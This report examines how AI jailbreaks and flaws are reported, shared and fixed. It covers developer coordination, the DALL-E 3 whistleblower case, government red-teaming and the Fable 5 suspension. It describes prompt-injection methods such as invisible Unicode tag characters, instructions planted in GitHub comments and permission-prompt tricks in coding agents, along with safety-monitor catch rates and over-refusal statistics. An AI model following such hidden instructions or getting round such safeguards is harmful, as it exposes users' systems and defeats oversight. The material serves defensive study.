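The Forum's membership is another limit. Just Security points out that SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, doesn't belong, and neither do any startups or smaller companies. "Inception" worked on eight services, and only five belong to Forum members, so a warning through the Forum wouldn't have reached the companies behind DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's service. The Forum plans a pilot with other leading developers, but a company that builds a travel assistant and the person who tested it would still be outside. The agreement is also meant for serious risks to national security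 and public safety, so it wouldn't cover most complaints about bias or bad advice.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

A company that warns its rivals about a jailbreak may reveal that its own model was vulnerable, and it gets nothing in return if they don't share their findings. The Forum acknowledges that sharing loses its value quickly when members fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

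The same companies have cooperated to prevent a shared loss. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies exchanged information through the Forum about adversarial distillation, which means training a competing model on their models' outputs without permission. US officials estimate that this costs Silicon Valley's AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit. A jailbreak of one company's model costs the others much less, unless it contributes to a disaster that leads to stricter rules for all of them.

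Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, gives companies another reason, or possibly an excuse, not to share. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes real concern inside AI companies that working together could attract regulators' attention, and cites Anthropic's request for guidance on what is allowed. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole made a similar request to Congress as head of the Forum, and also asked for clarity on export controls.

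Guidance is indeed lacking. In December 2024, US regulators withdrew guidelines that had listed kinds of collaboration they would normally not challenge. They asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026), but AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reported after the comment period closed that they hadn't issued a replacement. A company can ask the authorities about a specific plan, but Just Security notes that an answer often takes months, which is too slow when a jailbreak already works.

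A proposal published in Lawfare would have the antitrust agencies state that they will weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against any harm to competition, rather than treat cooperation on it as automatically illegal. Officials have doubted that AI companies need a special exemption. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any leading AI company that had a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement under which sharing technical details of cyber threats is unlikely to cause antitrust problems if companies do it properly.

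That makes antitrust a weak reason to withhold a particular jailbreak. A description of the attack and a suggested defence contain nothing about prices, customers or release dates, and the Forum's members have already exchanged attack descriptions and defences. Antitrust is a more reasonable concern for broader agreements. AI Central argues that a company that helps set a common safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market.

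### What silence leaves open

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives some idea of the harm that sharing reports could cause. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that Gleave runs, combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if the attack worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons.

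FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. FAR.AI's search never succeeded on the other two models, so it put the cost for them at more than $14,200. This doesn't prove that those models are secure, since FAR.AI used only basic attacks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a later jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with a cyberattack. But someone whose request Claude refuses can take it to a less secure model for very little money.

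Developers with strong safeguards perhaps should have told the others about jailbreaks that nobody has published. But the techniques in FAR.AI's test, which found 249 openings in Google's model, were already public. Google also belongs to the Forum, so it could have learned about them without a private warning from a rival.

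## Do flaws found in deployed products reach the model's developer?

A developer can rerun public jailbreaks on its own model at any time, but it has more difficulty learning about a flaw that appears in someone else's product.

Suppose a hardware shop has a website chatbot that answers questions about tools and cleaning products. The shop buys access to the model through a cloud host and has written its own instructions for it. A customer tells the chatbot they are writing a quiz for a safety course, and it explains how to make a toxic gas from two products the shop sells. The alarmed customer writes to the shop.

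### From the support desk to the developer

The support desk mostly handles refunds and late deliveries, and its staff may not know that the chatbot uses another company's model. The customer has probably sent only a screenshot of the last answer, but staff need the whole conversation, because the setup about the quiz may have made the jailbreak work. An employee could easily apologise, offer a voucher and close the ticket without passing the report on.

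If the ticket reaches the shop's engineers, they can see much more. They have the system prompt (the instructions the shop puts before every conversation), the filters they added, and perhaps a log of the exchange. They also know which model they chose, though not always the exact version, since a general name in the settings may point to whichever version is current.

The report is probably most likely to stop here. An engineer can add a line to the system prompt or block any answer that mentions toxic gas, and the chatbot will then refuse the request as the customer worded it. Either fix solves the shop's immediate problem, and the engineer can make it without thinking about other companies that use the same model.

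If the engineer contacts the cloud host, the host can find out which version its servers ran and whether its own filters were on. But its support staff may not be allowed to read the conversation, and they may see nothing wrong, because the service was running and the request went through. They could reasonably tell the shop to contact the developer.

The developer can't see the shop's system prompt or filters unless the shop sends them. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms don't ask for the model version or access route. If the developer has only the customer's description, it may be unable to reproduce the answer.

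| What the developer needs | Who has it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | The customer, and the shop if it keeps logs | The customer sends only the last answer |
| The exact model version | The host, and sometimes the shop | The version changes before anyone checks |
| The system prompt | The shop's engineers | The shop considers it confidential |
| The filters | The shop and the host, each for its own | Neither knows what the other has switched on |
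| The access route | The shop's engineers | The customer knows only the shop's website |

Even fairly reliable handovers can lose most reports. If the support desk, the engineers and the host each passed on 70% of the reports that deserved it, only 34% would reach the developer. If each passed on 50%, only 12.5% would. An engineer who wrote directly to the developer would remove one of these steps.

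Some companies don't want reports of flaws in their AI products. Piao and colleagues found that Skroutz, a Greek online marketplace, puts its own AI chatbot out of scope, and that Tripadvisor declares attacks on its AI systems ineligible. Someone who finds a flaw in such a product could try the model's developer instead, but only if they know who the developer is. Piao and colleagues therefore want vendors either to forward reports or to name their model supplier.

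### Finding the layer that failed

The shop's engineers can locate the fault by running the same conversation in several setups, adding one layer at a time. They need to run each setup many times because the answers vary. The table gives made-up results.

| Setup | Runs that gave the dangerous answer |
|---|---|
| The model alone, through the developer's own service | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| The model alone, through the cloud host | 19 of 50 (38%) |
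| The hosted model with the shop's system prompt | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| The hosted model with the shop's prompt and filters | 38 of 50 (76%) |

The model fails 40% of the time without any of the shop's additions, so the developer has a flaw to fix. The host makes no visible difference. The shop's system prompt roughly doubles the failure rate, perhaps because it tells the model to answer every product question in full, and the filters hardly help, so the shop needs to fix both. An engineer who tested only the live chatbot would see a 76% failure rate and could easily miss the model's own contribution to it.

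If the model on its own had refused all 50 times, the shop's prompt would be the most likely cause. The model could still be at fault, since 50 runs can miss a rare failure. If the developer's own service refused while the host's answered, the engineers should check whether both were running the same version of the model with the same filters.

"The model alone" is only an approximation for a hosted model, because the developer may screen or clean up text before the model receives it, and customers can't switch that off. The layers can also interact in ways nobody intended, as OLMo and its filter did at DEF CON.

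The test also can't show who should fix a flaw. The developer could argue that a model should follow its customers' instructions, even bad ones. The shop could reply that no hardware shop's instructions should get a model to explain how to make toxic gas. For something that dangerous, the shop has the better argument, and both companies should act.

The test does make the report much easier to send. The shop can tell the developer that the conversation worked in 20 of 50 runs on a named version with no system prompt. The developer can check this without seeing the shop's confidential instructions.

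### The DALL-E 3 reports

In late 2023, a flaw report followed part of this route inside Microsoft, which offered Copilot Designer, an image generator built on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, was testing DALL-E 3 on his own initiative when he found a way around some of its safeguards against harmful images. He gives his account in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), a letter to Microsoft's board with several of his other letters attached.

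Jones told his managers about the flaw on December 1, 2023, and they asked him to also report it to Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. In a reply the same day, which Jones later gave to GeekWire, the security staff wrote that they monitored Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts, that the flaw didn't seem to affect either, and that he should submit feedback through OpenAI's website. They then closed the case.

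Jones sent details of the vulnerability through OpenAI's website on December 9 and heard nothing. On December 14 he published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3, and wrote that the vulnerability was still unfixed that morning. Microsoft had an observer on that board, so he told his managers about the letter. His manager soon told him Microsoft's legal department demanded he delete it, and he reluctantly did. Jones says the lawyers never explained why, and that he still didn't know in March whether Microsoft had given the letter to OpenAI's board.

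On January 30, 2024, Jones wrote to two US senators, a member of the House of Representatives and Washington State's attorney general. Fake explicit images of Taylor Swift had spread the week before, and the news site 404 Media had traced them to a group that used Microsoft's image generator among other tools. Jones called this an example of the abuse he had worried about, but he didn't claim in the letter that anyone had used his technique.

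Both companies disputed the finding. Microsoft told GeekWire that it had investigated and confirmed that his techniques did not bypass the safety filters in any of its own image products. It had pointed him to OpenAI's standard channels because the report concerned an OpenAI product, and a senior Microsoft product leader had also passed his feedback on to OpenAI. OpenAI said it investigated the report as soon as it received it and confirmed that the technique did not bypass its safety systems.

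If the companies are right, the report reached the developer, possibly by two routes, but nobody told Jones. The companies didn't say in their statements when they investigated, and Jones didn't describe the technique in his letters, so outsiders can't tell who was right about the technique. A fix made after December 14 could explain the disagreement, but neither company mentioned one.

Jones kept testing, and his later complaints were mostly about the images Copilot Designer produced from ordinary prompts. For example, "car accident" sometimes gave him sexualised images of women. OpenAI already knew about this kind of problem. Its October 2023 documentation described how an early version of DALL-E 3 could produce suggestive images, particularly of women, from innocent prompts.

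Jones told the Associated Press that the core issue lay with OpenAI's model, but that ChatGPT's own safeguards already dealt with many of the problems (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). On his account, Microsoft's Copilot Designer used the same model with much weaker protection. Copying ChatGPT's safeguards would therefore have done more for Copilot Designer's users than passing his reports on to OpenAI.

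Reports also failed to get from one department to another. Jones sent several to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. He says the email address he used went to five employees and gave him no tracking number. When he met a senior leader for Copilot Designer, he learned that the office didn't forward reports about the product to the product team. Microsoft has described its internal reporting channels as robust. Jones is the only source for most of what happened inside the company, but the message that closed his ticket supports his complaint that staff treated an AI flaw as someone else's responsibility.

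On March 6, 2024, Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, asking for warnings and an investigation. The FTC confirmed receiving his letter. Within two days Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts he had criticised, including "pro choice" and "four twenty", but violent car crash scenes remained a problem, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Microsoft attributed the changes to continuous monitoring and adjustment, according to GZERO Media's *Troubling images plague Microsoft's Copilot*. The timing suggests that the publicity helped, since Jones had complained internally for three months before these first visible changes.

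### Text that only the model can read

A developer can receive a report and still not fix the flaw because it thinks the product's maker should. One such disagreement concerns invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number, includes a block of "tag" characters that don't appear on screen. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains that they originally marked a text's language. An attacker can use them to write a command that looks like blank space to a person but that some models read and follow.

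Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that used Anthropic's Claude models, passed invisible characters to the model. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, Anthropic did not intend to change how its models treat these characters, which left Amazon and everyone else building on Claude to deal with them. The writer, a security researcher, knew of only one company, OpenAI, that had dealt with the problem in its model or API. CISO2CISO, a site that reposted press coverage of the case, quotes Anthropic as replying that it was "unable to identify any security impact".

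The researcher also had trouble reporting the flaw to Amazon. He found no official bounty for the product, so on July 5, 2025, he wrote to an email address from GitHub. Amazon's disclosure program did not cover its AI products at first, so Amazon accepted the report only after a delay. That October, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) publicly acknowledged the findings but noted that an attack needed an open chat session and a command that accessed a malicious file.

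Other products had the same problem. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that Sourcegraph fixed it in its coding assistant Amp. In the code editor Windsurf, much as in the hardware shop's test, the result depended on which model the user had selected. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed the hidden instructions, whereas Windsurf's own SWE-1 model could apparently detect the characters but couldn't yet interpret them as instructions. The researcher expected SWE-1's resistance to disappear as such models became more capable.

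Leaving this to the product's maker has some merit. A company that builds a coding assistant knows whether its users ever need invisible characters. The characters have legitimate uses, such as in some flag emoji, so a model developer that removed them for everyone might break a product that depends on them.

If a model's developer removes tag characters, it protects every product built on the model at once. Otherwise each product maker has to hear about the problem and write much the same filter, and small companies that have never heard of tag characters won't do it. The developer could remove them by default and let customers who need them switch them back on. The researcher says he had told all the major model vendors about the problem, most of them more than 16 months earlier, so ignorance doesn't explain why it remained. Piao and colleagues mention an earlier group of academics who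 reported a similar attack, using imperceptible characters, to the makers of commercial language models. The academics got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

### Faults in the software around the model

Some flaws in AI products are not for the model's developer to fix. An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that turns the model's output into actions such as reading a file or running a command. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes attacks that Elad Meged of the security firm Novee carried out on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He delivered the attacks through prompt injection, but concluded that the vulnerabilities were in how the harness determined what to trust.

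In one kind of attack, an agent approved a command because it looked harmless, then posted the output publicly because that was the default. Each decision was reasonable alone, but together they could leak secrets. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) reports three such vulnerabilities in Claude Code and one each in Google's and OpenAI's agents, all of which the companies had fixed before Novee published its findings.

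Retraining the model would have been an indirect way to fix these flaws. If they had been in the hardware shop's own code, the shop could have fixed them without telling the developer. So it would be a mistake to forward every downstream report, and a developer that received them all would spend much of its time sending them back.

When several products share a fault in their harnesses, each maker needs its own report. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* describes such a fault, which the security company Wiz found in six coding assistants in early 2026. An attacker could put a harmless-looking file in a code repository and have it secretly point to a sensitive file on the user's computer. The assistant would ask for permission to edit the harmless-looking file and then change the sensitive one.

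Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the problem in their products. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but hadn't fixed it when Wiz published in July. Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability in Claude Code, arguing that a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit is responsible for that decision. But in several of the tools, the permission request showed only the harmless filename. Wiz has the better argument about those tools, because users can hardly be responsible for changing a file they didn't know was involved.

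Anthropic makes Claude Code itself, and in this dispute it placed responsibility on the user. In the dispute over invisible characters, where Anthropic was the supplier, it also placed responsibility on the next party along, the company building on Claude. Two disputes are too few to establish a general policy, and Anthropic repeatedly fixed and paid for the flaws that Meged reported.

Meged welcomed the payments but thought they could give a misleading signal. Each time Anthropic fixed a flaw, he learned from the fix where the new boundary lay and found another way past it. A bounty treats each finding as a separate bug, so the company can close every report without fixing the underlying weakness. A deployer that saw only the closed reports would overestimate the agent's safety.

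### Fixes that deployers don't hear about

Developers also need to pass information about flaws to the companies that use their products. Security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University found a way to hijack AI tools on GitHub by planting instructions in comments. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the attack worked on tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

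According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, all three companies paid for the report, but none assigned a CVE number or published a security advisory. Anthropic did update the security advice in its documentation. GitHub first dismissed the finding as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. Guan's main objection was that companies often stay on one version of such a tool, and without a CVE number, their vulnerability scanners won't flag it as vulnerable. They may never learn that they should replace it.

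Cursor handled a later report in much the same way, although it fixed the problem quickly. On July 20, 2026, Manifold Security told Cursor that a malicious repository could run commands on a user's computer before the user had agreed to trust the repository. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that Cursor released a fix on July 23, then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory. Cursor argued that the user had to open an attacker's repository first. Manifold replied that the product is meant for opening repositories, and that Cursor had assigned a CVE number to an earlier flaw with the same precondition.

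These were flaws in software that people install. A developer can repair a hosted model without its customers installing anything, so it has less reason to announce the repair. The hardware shop would still benefit from knowing, because it could check its logs for earlier uses of the same jailbreak and rerun its own tests in case the repair had made the chatbot refuse harmless questions about bleach.

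### Contracts and routes for deployers

The law seldom requires a company like the hardware shop to tell the model's developer about a flaw, so the duty would have to come from its contracts. A useful clause would have to cover flaws in the model itself, because a duty to report stolen passwords or customers who misuse the service wouldn't necessarily apply to a jailbreak that a customer reports. The clause would also have to say whether the shop should inform the host or the developer, since a shop that buys through a host may deal mainly with the host. It should also require the recipient to reply, because otherwise the shop will be in the same position as Jones was after he used OpenAI's website.

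Large customers may negotiate private contracts, so outsiders can't fully determine from public terms what deployers must report. A company with a dedicated account manager may also have a much better way to report flaws than its written terms suggest.

The shop can also use the developers' public channels, such as OpenAI's feedback form, but these are open to anyone, whether or not they have built on the model. In the DALL-E 3 case, Microsoft also had a senior product leader who could contact OpenAI directly, but a hardware shop probably has no one who can do that.

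A separate reporting route for deployers could solve several problems in the worked example. The shop could log in with the account it uses to buy access and attach the identifier of the request that produced the bad answer. The developer or host could then look up the version and settings automatically, and read the conversation only if the shop agreed. The developer could prioritize reports that include a test on the model alone, since these are easy to confirm. It should also promise not to suspend the shop's account merely because the shop reported a customer's jailbreak, since otherwise the shop would be safest saying nothing.

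### Models that anyone can download

If the shop instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, its engineers know exactly which version answered the customer and can test the model without hidden filters in the way. This makes the fault easier to locate. The fault is also easier to work around, because the shop can retrain its own copy if it has the expertise.

However, a repair by the developer is much less effective. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the copies already in use stay as they are. The shop has to hear about the new version, download it and test the chatbot again. If it trained the old copy further on its product catalogue, it also has to repeat the training or find a way to transfer it. When curl's cookie bug was fixed, Fedora's maintainers could apply one small change to an older version of curl. Retraining a model may change a large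 share of its weights, and those changes are much harder to merge with a customer's modifications.

Flaws in installed software can remain after the developer learns of them. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that the security company AIR found a flaw in 2026 that let attackers replace a plugin's reviewed code in four coding agents. AIR told all four companies in June. Anthropic and OpenAI released patched versions, Microsoft hadn't done so by mid-September, and Google retired its agent, Gemini CLI, without fixing it. People who still use Gemini CLI remain exposed. The developer of an open-weight model could similarly stop supporting an old version, and the shop's chatbot would keep running it unchanged.

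Flaws are also harder to trace in modified copies of a model. Suppose the shop had downloaded a version that a hobbyist had retrained to be more talkative. The jailbreak might come from the original model or from the retraining, so the engineers would need to run the conversation on both versions. If only the modified copy fails, the original developer has little to fix, and the engineers may have to report the flaw to an anonymous account on a website that hosts models. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that spread through such retraining as a subject for future work on FLARE-AI.

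Using an open-weight model through a cloud host avoids some of these difficulties. The host controls the copy, so it could switch all its customers to a corrected version at once. A report that reached only the host could therefore still lead to a fix for many products, though not for people running copies elsewhere.

### How many reports arrive

These cases show that reports can stall at almost every point on the route, but not how often they do. Researchers and journalists tend to write about reports that companies ignored or disputed. If a shop's engineer sends the developer a clear report and gets a fix a week later, there may be no public record of it.

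The two broadest studies of AI flaw reporting, by Piao and colleagues and by Longpre and colleagues, didn't follow a set of reports from products to the developers of the underlying models. Neither study therefore shows, even roughly, what share of the relevant reports reaches those developers. Piao and colleagues suggest that future work should look at which department receives AI reports.

A bounty platform could help produce a first estimate of how often these flaws reach the developer. It could take a random sample of closed reports about products built on other companies' models, and researchers could try to reproduce each flaw on the model alone. They would keep only the reports where the model failed without the product's prompt or filters, because the others don't need to go to the developer. They would then ask the product's maker whether it had forwarded each report and ask the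 developer whether it had received it, since a forwarded report can get lost. The sample would have to be recent because old reports may concern model versions that are no longer available.

If 30% of 200 such reports had reached the developer, the 95% interval would run from about 24% to 37%. That would be precise enough to tell whether most of these reports were not reaching it.

A second study could show where reports get lost. With permission from the management of several deployers and developers, testers could report real but fairly harmless flaws to the deployers' ordinary support desks, whose staff wouldn't know which reports belonged to the study. Each report would contain a unique phrase so researchers could recognise it later. They would record how far each report got, how long each step took, which details were lost and whether anyone replied to the tester. To test whether a direct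 reporting route helps, researchers could link one to the accounts of half the deployers, chosen at random.

Companies that volunteered would probably handle reports better than average, so the overall rate and the delays would look better than they are elsewhere. Harmless flaws might also get less attention than serious ones, such as a model giving out a recipe for toxic gas. The researchers could partly check for the effect of severity by comparing the results with the bounty platform's sample, which would include more serious flaws.

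## Are reported jailbreaks fixed?

Even when a report reaches the developer and the developer confirms it, "fixed" can mean several things:

- *The exact prompt fails.* Anyone who copies the text from the report gets a refusal.
- *Its variants fail.* The same request in other words, or in another language, doesn't work either.
- *The whole method fails.* Someone who understands why the jailbreak worked can't write a new prompt that works for the same reason.
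- *The fix lasts.* The jailbreak still fails after the developer releases its next model.

Suppose a researcher reports a universal jailbreak but withholds some related prompts to test the fix. The table shows made-up results for 50 runs of each kind of prompt.

| Prompts | Successes before the fix | Successes after the fix | Successes on the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported prompt | 45 | 0 | 0 |
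| Rewordings of it | 42 | 4 | 17 |
| New prompts that use the same method | 40 | 33 | 36 |

Someone who knows the method would still succeed about two times in three by rewording the reported jailbreak, even though the developer could truthfully say that the original no longer works. Many of the rewordings work again on the next model.

### What a developer does with a report

The simplest fix is a filter rule that blocks a particular phrase or pattern. An engineer can add one quickly, but it usually stops only the reported prompt and close copies.

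The developer can block more variants of a jailbreak by training a classifier on examples based on the report, usually with many artificial variations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards that such a report could improve. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or hacking and passes them to a slower model, which blocks answers that break OpenAI's rules. On two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If they detect a possible problem, the answer pauses until a separate check finishes.

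This monitoring caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases in a deliberately difficult test set. Because some cases get past it, OpenAI also trains the model itself to refuse. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added training examples in areas where earlier models had refused too little or too much.

Some of these repairs don't carry over to a new model. Patterns of internal activity differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune separate classifiers to monitor them in each one. Refusals can also get worse from one release to the next. On a cybersecurity test built from real traffic, GPT-5.4 scored 0.964, GPT-5.5 scored 0.928 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.981. A developer that doesn't rerun old jailbreaks on each new model could easily miss a drop like GPT-5.5's.

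The developer can also act against the user's account. OpenAI may restrict what a suspicious user can do, ask them to apply to a program for vetted researchers, or ban them. The jailbreak still works, but it becomes harder to develop and use. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can include an identifier for the user with each request, so that OpenAI can act against one person instead of the whole product. The hardware shop with the chatbot would then be less likely to lose its account because a customer tried a jailbreak.

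### The cost in refused requests

A model that refused everything would have no jailbreaks, so a fix should be judged both by how well it blocks them and by the share of ordinary requests that still work. OpenAI tests both for biology, using the models without the outside monitoring. The table converts OpenAI's scores into failure rates.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
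| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 15.2% | 30.4% | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Unsafe answers to the most severe requests | 10.0% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 5.7% |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, unsafe answers fell by more than half, but refusals of harmless requests doubled. GPT-5.5 then refused far fewer harmless requests while giving only slightly more unsafe answers, so better training can improve the trade-off. With Sol, OpenAI nearly eliminated these mistaken refusals but accepted what it calls a slight safety regression.

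OpenAI made the opposite choice for hacking. Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this inconveniences people with legitimate requests, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

### Reports from government testers in 2025

The best-documented jailbreak reports come from two government bodies, CAISI in the US and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the UK. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of this work on September 12, 2025.

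OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives the only firm fix time. OpenAI took one business day to repair the two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product. It recognised the danger only after combining the flaws with an attack on the model. If someone had found just one of the flaws and reported it straight away, the report might well have received a low severity rating.

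In May 2025, AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again.

OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports and triaged all of them. Some led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to further training of its classifiers. OpenAI also tested its monitoring against a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks. But it did not publish how long fixes took or how many of the reports it had fully resolved.

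There is some evidence that the repairs went beyond the reported prompts. Towards the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and set off many warnings while developing one. OpenAI relays AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. If the patches had stopped only the reported prompts, the next jailbreak should have stayed about as easy to find.

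Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its Constitutional Classifiers, before and after release. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but after one universal jailbreak it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of vulnerability. This is the clearest public example of a developer trying to stop a jailbreak method rather than individual prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how many reports it received, how long each repair took or what a retest found, so it's hard to tell how well the new design worked.

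Both governments have backed these accounts but added little detail. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, wrote that the work had led to concrete security improvements, and the UK AI Security Institute described its role in finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Both referred readers to the companies' posts.

The testers had help that few other people get. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. It also switched off account bans. Anthropic showed the testers its classifiers' scores and documents about known weaknesses, and the teams were in touch daily at critical times.

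This access probably made the flaws easier to fix as well as to find. A tester who can see that the classifier gave a harmful conversation a low score can tell the developer which layer failed. The hardware shop's engineers would have to run the conversation many times in different setups to find that out.

### The same testers in 2026

AISI has kept finding universal jailbreaks. In its tests of GPT-5.5, it took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

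AISI tested the next model family, GPT-5.6, in several rounds. In every round up to the system card's publication on July 9, 2026, it found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, and the model seemed to lose none of its ability on public hacking tests.

OpenAI says that before launch it worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported. AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. Both statements can be true only if "mitigate" means stopping the reported prompts, and perhaps some variants, from working. OpenAI does not claim to have stopped the underlying methods, and it calls jailbreaks an endemic issue for AI models.

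OpenAI says in reply to AISI's results that the testers had help real attackers wouldn't have. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the wording of OpenAI's policies, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would have to guess at all of this, and OpenAI might ban them before they succeeded.

That is a good reason not to assume that an ordinary criminal could do the same in an afternoon. It's less reassuring about the jailbreaks themselves, because people can use a jailbreak without the access that helped someone else find it. Attackers also have months to work on a model after release, and there are many more of them.

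OpenAI has published one unusually clear measurement of a repair. It spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time, counted on a standard AI chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tried the best one on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks:

| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.0% |
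| With the jailbreak, original safeguards on | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, improved safeguards on | 0% |

The first two rows show that an attacker using the jailbreak would have kept nearly all of the model's ability. The last two show that the fix stopped this attack on the tested tasks. OpenAI limits its claim to this one attack, which is sensible given AISI's results. OpenAI found this jailbreak itself. If it published the same four numbers for jailbreaks that outsiders report, plus a row for new prompts that use the same method, people could judge how far its fixes go.

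### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a report about one jailbreak led to two of Anthropic's models going offline. The models were Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public, and Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and which Anthropic had given to a small group of trusted partners. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's protections. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, hosts its models in the cloud and has built products on them.

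Most of the times below come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's statements.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11, evening | Amazon calls US officials about the jailbreak; at least five other companies also call by the next morning |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a source at the company |
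| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an order to block all foreign nationals |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the order |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |

The order was an export control that covered foreigners living in the US and even Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The order lasted 18 days.

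The public accounts establish whom Amazon told in government, but not when it told Anthropic. According to *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who contacted senior officials. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Fix this code* that, three days after the suspension, it was still unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic or why it had tested the model. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

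The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a claim by White House adviser David Sacks that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence from the government and that the order gave no details.

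Both could be true. Officials may have demanded a repair without explaining what was wrong, and Amodei may have thought the finding too minor to justify withdrawing the model. In any case, by that evening Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. About 100 security professionals signed a letter making a similar argument. An administration official told Axios that the government considered Mythos more dangerous than other models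 on the market, but the reported jailbreak didn't unlock the model's most dangerous abilities.

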